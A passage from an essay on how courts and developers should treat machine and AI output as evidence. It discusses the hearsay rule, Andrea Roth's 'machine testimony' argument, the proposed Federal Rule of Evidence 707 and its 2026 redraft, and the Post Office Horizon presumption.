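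Even this modest change has been slow to arrive. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which came into force in October, didn't alter the part of the rules on hearsay, where the change was due to go. Such rules also have limited power. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) records the committee's view that its rules can't determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, the law judges have made through their decisions. The presumption about computers is also part of the common law, so abolishing it would probably take an Act of Parliament or a decision by a senior court.

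### Why machine output is usually not hearsay

American courts face the question of whether a machine can testify when they apply the hearsay rule, which generally stops a party from proving a fact by repeating what somebody said outside court. If a neighbour told a police officer that she saw the defendant's car, the prosecutor should normally call the neighbour as a witness, so that the defence can ask how far away she was and whether she dislikes the defendant. The Federal Rules of Evidence define hearsay in terms of people's statements, so the rule doesn't usually apply to what a machine prints.

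A federal appeals court applied this definition in the 2015 case *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*. The defendant said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. The prosecution produced a Google Earth image with a marker on the American side, at coordinates an agent had read from her GPS device. The court held that the marker was not hearsay if the program had placed it automatically, but would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it by hand. South African law draws a similar line. Polity's *The witness you may not need* (2026) reports a ruling that phone records may count as real evidence, like a physical object, instead of hearsay, depending on how they were created.

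Judges thus mostly agree with the philosophers who hold that only persons testify. Sparrow and Flenady concluded from this view that a machine's output is worth nothing unless a person vouches for it. In court, however, denying that the machine made a statement removes one of the main obstacles to using its output, the hearsay rule. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, explains that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That is a good reason not to apply the hearsay rule to machines, but it leaves open what should protect the other party instead.

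In her 2017 article *Machine Testimony*, Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that some machine evidence depends on the credibility of its source, just as human testimony does. A program can mislead because somebody designed it to, because its output is ambiguous, or because its analysis is faulty, and these dangers resemble a witness's dishonesty, unclear speech and bad judgement. She cites a New York murder case in which two programs analysed the same DNA evidence and reached different conclusions about whether it implicated the defendant. A jury shown only one result would have had no reason to suspect that another program would disagree.

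Roth proposed testing machines in ways that serve the purpose of cross-examination, without putting a program on the witness stand. For example, the defence could have access to the program before trial so that it can try different inputs and look for errors. This is more useful than asking whether machines are really witnesses. A lawyer cross-examines a neighbour about a car she saw to find out whether her statement would have been different if the car had been different. An expert with access to a program can answer the same sort of question by changing the data and running the program again. In one respect the program is easier to examine, because the expert can repeat the test under different conditions, while the neighbour can't repeat what she saw.

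### Proposed Rule 707

Under Rule 702, a federal court must find that an expert's evidence will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. The Advisory Committee noticed that a party might avoid these standards by leaving out the expert. For example, a police employee who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program could report the match without knowing anything about how the program works.

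The Committee responded by proposing Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The draft would have required machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the Rule 702 standards if the same conclusion would count as expert evidence coming from a witness. It exempted simple scientific instruments, such as ordinary thermometers.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) reports two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others disagreed about whether courts should ever admit such evidence without an expert to explain it. Some critics feared the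 rule would encourage parties not to call experts. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes Roth's answer that "the status quo already allows this".

In May 2026 the Committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence and to require notice to the other side. The new version also ordinarily requires an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, although in exceptional circumstances a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The Committee's draft guidance lists what a judge should consider, and much of that list would also help a developer decide whether to believe an AI checker.

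| What the draft guidance asks | What the developer could ask about an AI checker |
| --- | --- |
| Does the training data represent the population in this case? | Did the model learn from code like that in her image library? |
| Has anyone validated the process in circumstances similar enough to this case? | Has anyone tested the checker on image decoders with known memory errors? |
| Which records does the system keep, and can anyone reproduce or audit the output? | Is there a log, and does a second run give the same verdict? |
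| Have people independent of the developer evaluated it, and do they and the opponent have access? | Has anyone besides the vendor tested it, and can she test it herself? |

Under the guidance, a judge should usually find that a system whose results nobody can explain hasn't met the standard. The party offering the evidence can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system learned and by showing, for instance through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Duede's objection to relying on a track record alone also applies here. The validation in similar circumstances that the guidance calls for partly answers this objection, but judges then face the same reference class problem as the developer.

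On 7 May the Committee decided to have technology experts and lawyers examine the redraft at the fall meeting instead of putting it out for comment, partly to find out whether such a rule is needed. Its parent committee met in June, and in August U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) listed changes to two other evidence rules but not Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules. Judges can still apply Rule 702 when an expert relies on AI, but they have no rule written for AI output offered without an expert.

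### Who can find the fault

Section 69 and the presumption that replaced it could both put the burden of proof on somebody who had no access to the machine. A shopkeeper with a printout from her bank might have been unable to prove, as section 69 required, that the bank's computer was working properly. Under the presumption, the burden fell on a subpostmaster who couldn't prove that Horizon was faulty. A better rule would take into account who holds the records and who can run the tests.

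The same point applies to a default right to believe an AI checker. Having no defeater should reassure the developer only if she would probably have come across one had something been wrong. Suppose that 10% of the libraries a checker approves are flawed, and that she hears of no problem with hers for a year. If she had an 80% chance of hearing about a real flaw, the chance that her library is flawed falls from 10% to about 2%. If the vendor keeps complaints to itself, and she had only a 5% chance of hearing about one, the chance that her library is flawed falls only to about 9.5%, even though she has no defeater in either case.

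An anti-reductionist could answer that small children are entitled to believe their parents although they could hardly ever catch them in an error. That seems right for a single belief. Over time, however, a source is more likely to become and stay reliable if the people who notice its errors can prove them and get them corrected. Subpostmasters noticed Horizon's errors for years, but while they couldn't prove them, the Post Office went on treating the system as sound. Like norms of honesty in human testimony, the means of rebutting a machine's reports therefore help to make it reasonable to trust those reports by default, even for people who never try to rebut one.

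The Advisory Committee has drafted a default of this kind for images and recordings that may be deepfakes, or convincing fakes made with AI. Someone who says that a video is fake would first have to produce evidence, and the other side would then have to show that the video is more likely than not authentic. The Committee is holding this draft in reserve because only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with the problem. It is reasonable to give more protection at the start to someone whom an opaque program has matched to a stranger's photograph. She has much less with which to challenge the match than someone who appears in a fake video, who can often say where she really was and may have a witness or a receipt.

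### Why burdens of proof are not theories of knowledge

The comparison with courts can also mislead, because burdens of proof depend on more than what people have good reason to believe. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is generally worse than acquitting a guilty one. If a system that is right nine times out of ten reports a shortfall, an auditor may reasonably believe that money is missing and go to look for it, but a jury shouldn't convict anyone on that evidence alone. Some philosophers think that knowledge also requires more evidence when the stakes are higher, so they would see a smaller gap between the standards for conviction and for knowledge. But even they don't usually think that being in court itself changes how much evidence someone needs.

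A court can also presume something that nobody believes. Courts presume that every defendant is innocent, yet a prosecutor who has read the file may have excellent reasons to think that a particular defendant is guilty. The presumption governs how people treat the defendant until the trial is over. Similarly, a judge who presumes that a computer was working has decided how the trial will proceed, but the jury may still disbelieve the printout.

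Some legal rules are shaped by practical burdens unrelated to reliability. Baroness Levitt objected to section 69 because proving every text message would take too long, and her objection would be just as strong if phones were less accurate. Limited time can also justify a developer's decision to ship her product without further checks, but it doesn't give her any more reason to believe that the library is free of memory errors.

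Courts also have an advantage over the developer, because the opposing side in a trial has a strong motive to find errors in a machine's report. A default can work tolerably well if that side has the records and money to look for them. When an AI checker approves the image library, the vendor, the developer and her manager would all like the approval to be correct. The person with the strongest motive to prove it wrong may be an attacker, who won't tell them what he finds.
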